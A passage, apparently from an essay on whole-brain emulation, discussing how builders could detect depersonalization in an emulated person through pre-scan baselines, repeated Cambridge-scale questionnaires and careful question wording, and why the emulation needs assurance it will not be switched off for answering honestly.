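Detachment would therefore most plausibly go unnoticed because the builders miss it, or hear about it and mislabel it, even though the emulated person knows about it. It seems much less likely that an emulated adult would become severely detached at startup without realizing it. It is easier to imagine an emulation being unaware if the main change is a gradual loss of emotion, or if it has been detached for many years.

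### Asking directly, and asking again

The simplest precaution is to question the person before the scan and ask the emulation the same questions at regular intervals. The builders could use the Cambridge scale along with specific questions about affection, compassion and pleasure. This would give them evidence of how the emulated person felt as well as how well they worked. Comparing answers over time would also show whether the strangeness was fading as expected.

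A baseline from before the scan is particularly useful for later copies, because comparing a copy only with last month's version of itself could hide a problem that began years earlier. The baseline could also show that the person was already depersonalized before the scan, and it would reveal changes that a fixed cut-off misses. Someone who scored 15 on the Cambridge scale before the scan and 65 afterwards would still be below the usual threshold of 70, even though their experience had changed a great deal.

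Frequent checks could use the two-question version of the scale, which asks about a veil between oneself and the world and about suddenly feeling unreal or cut off. According to Michal and colleagues, it identifies 78.9% of people with clinically significant depersonalization but flags 14.3% of people without it. A high score would therefore justify a longer conversation but not a diagnosis.

The wording would need care, because the short version asks how often people have been "bothered" by these experiences. An emulated person who had grown used to feeling unreal could truthfully answer "not at all". It would be better to ask first whether they feel unreal, and then whether it bothers them.

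Even well-chosen questions will not help much if the emulated person is afraid to answer honestly. The builders would have to promise not to respond to a report of detachment by switching the person off or altering them without consent, and the person would need good reason to believe that promise.
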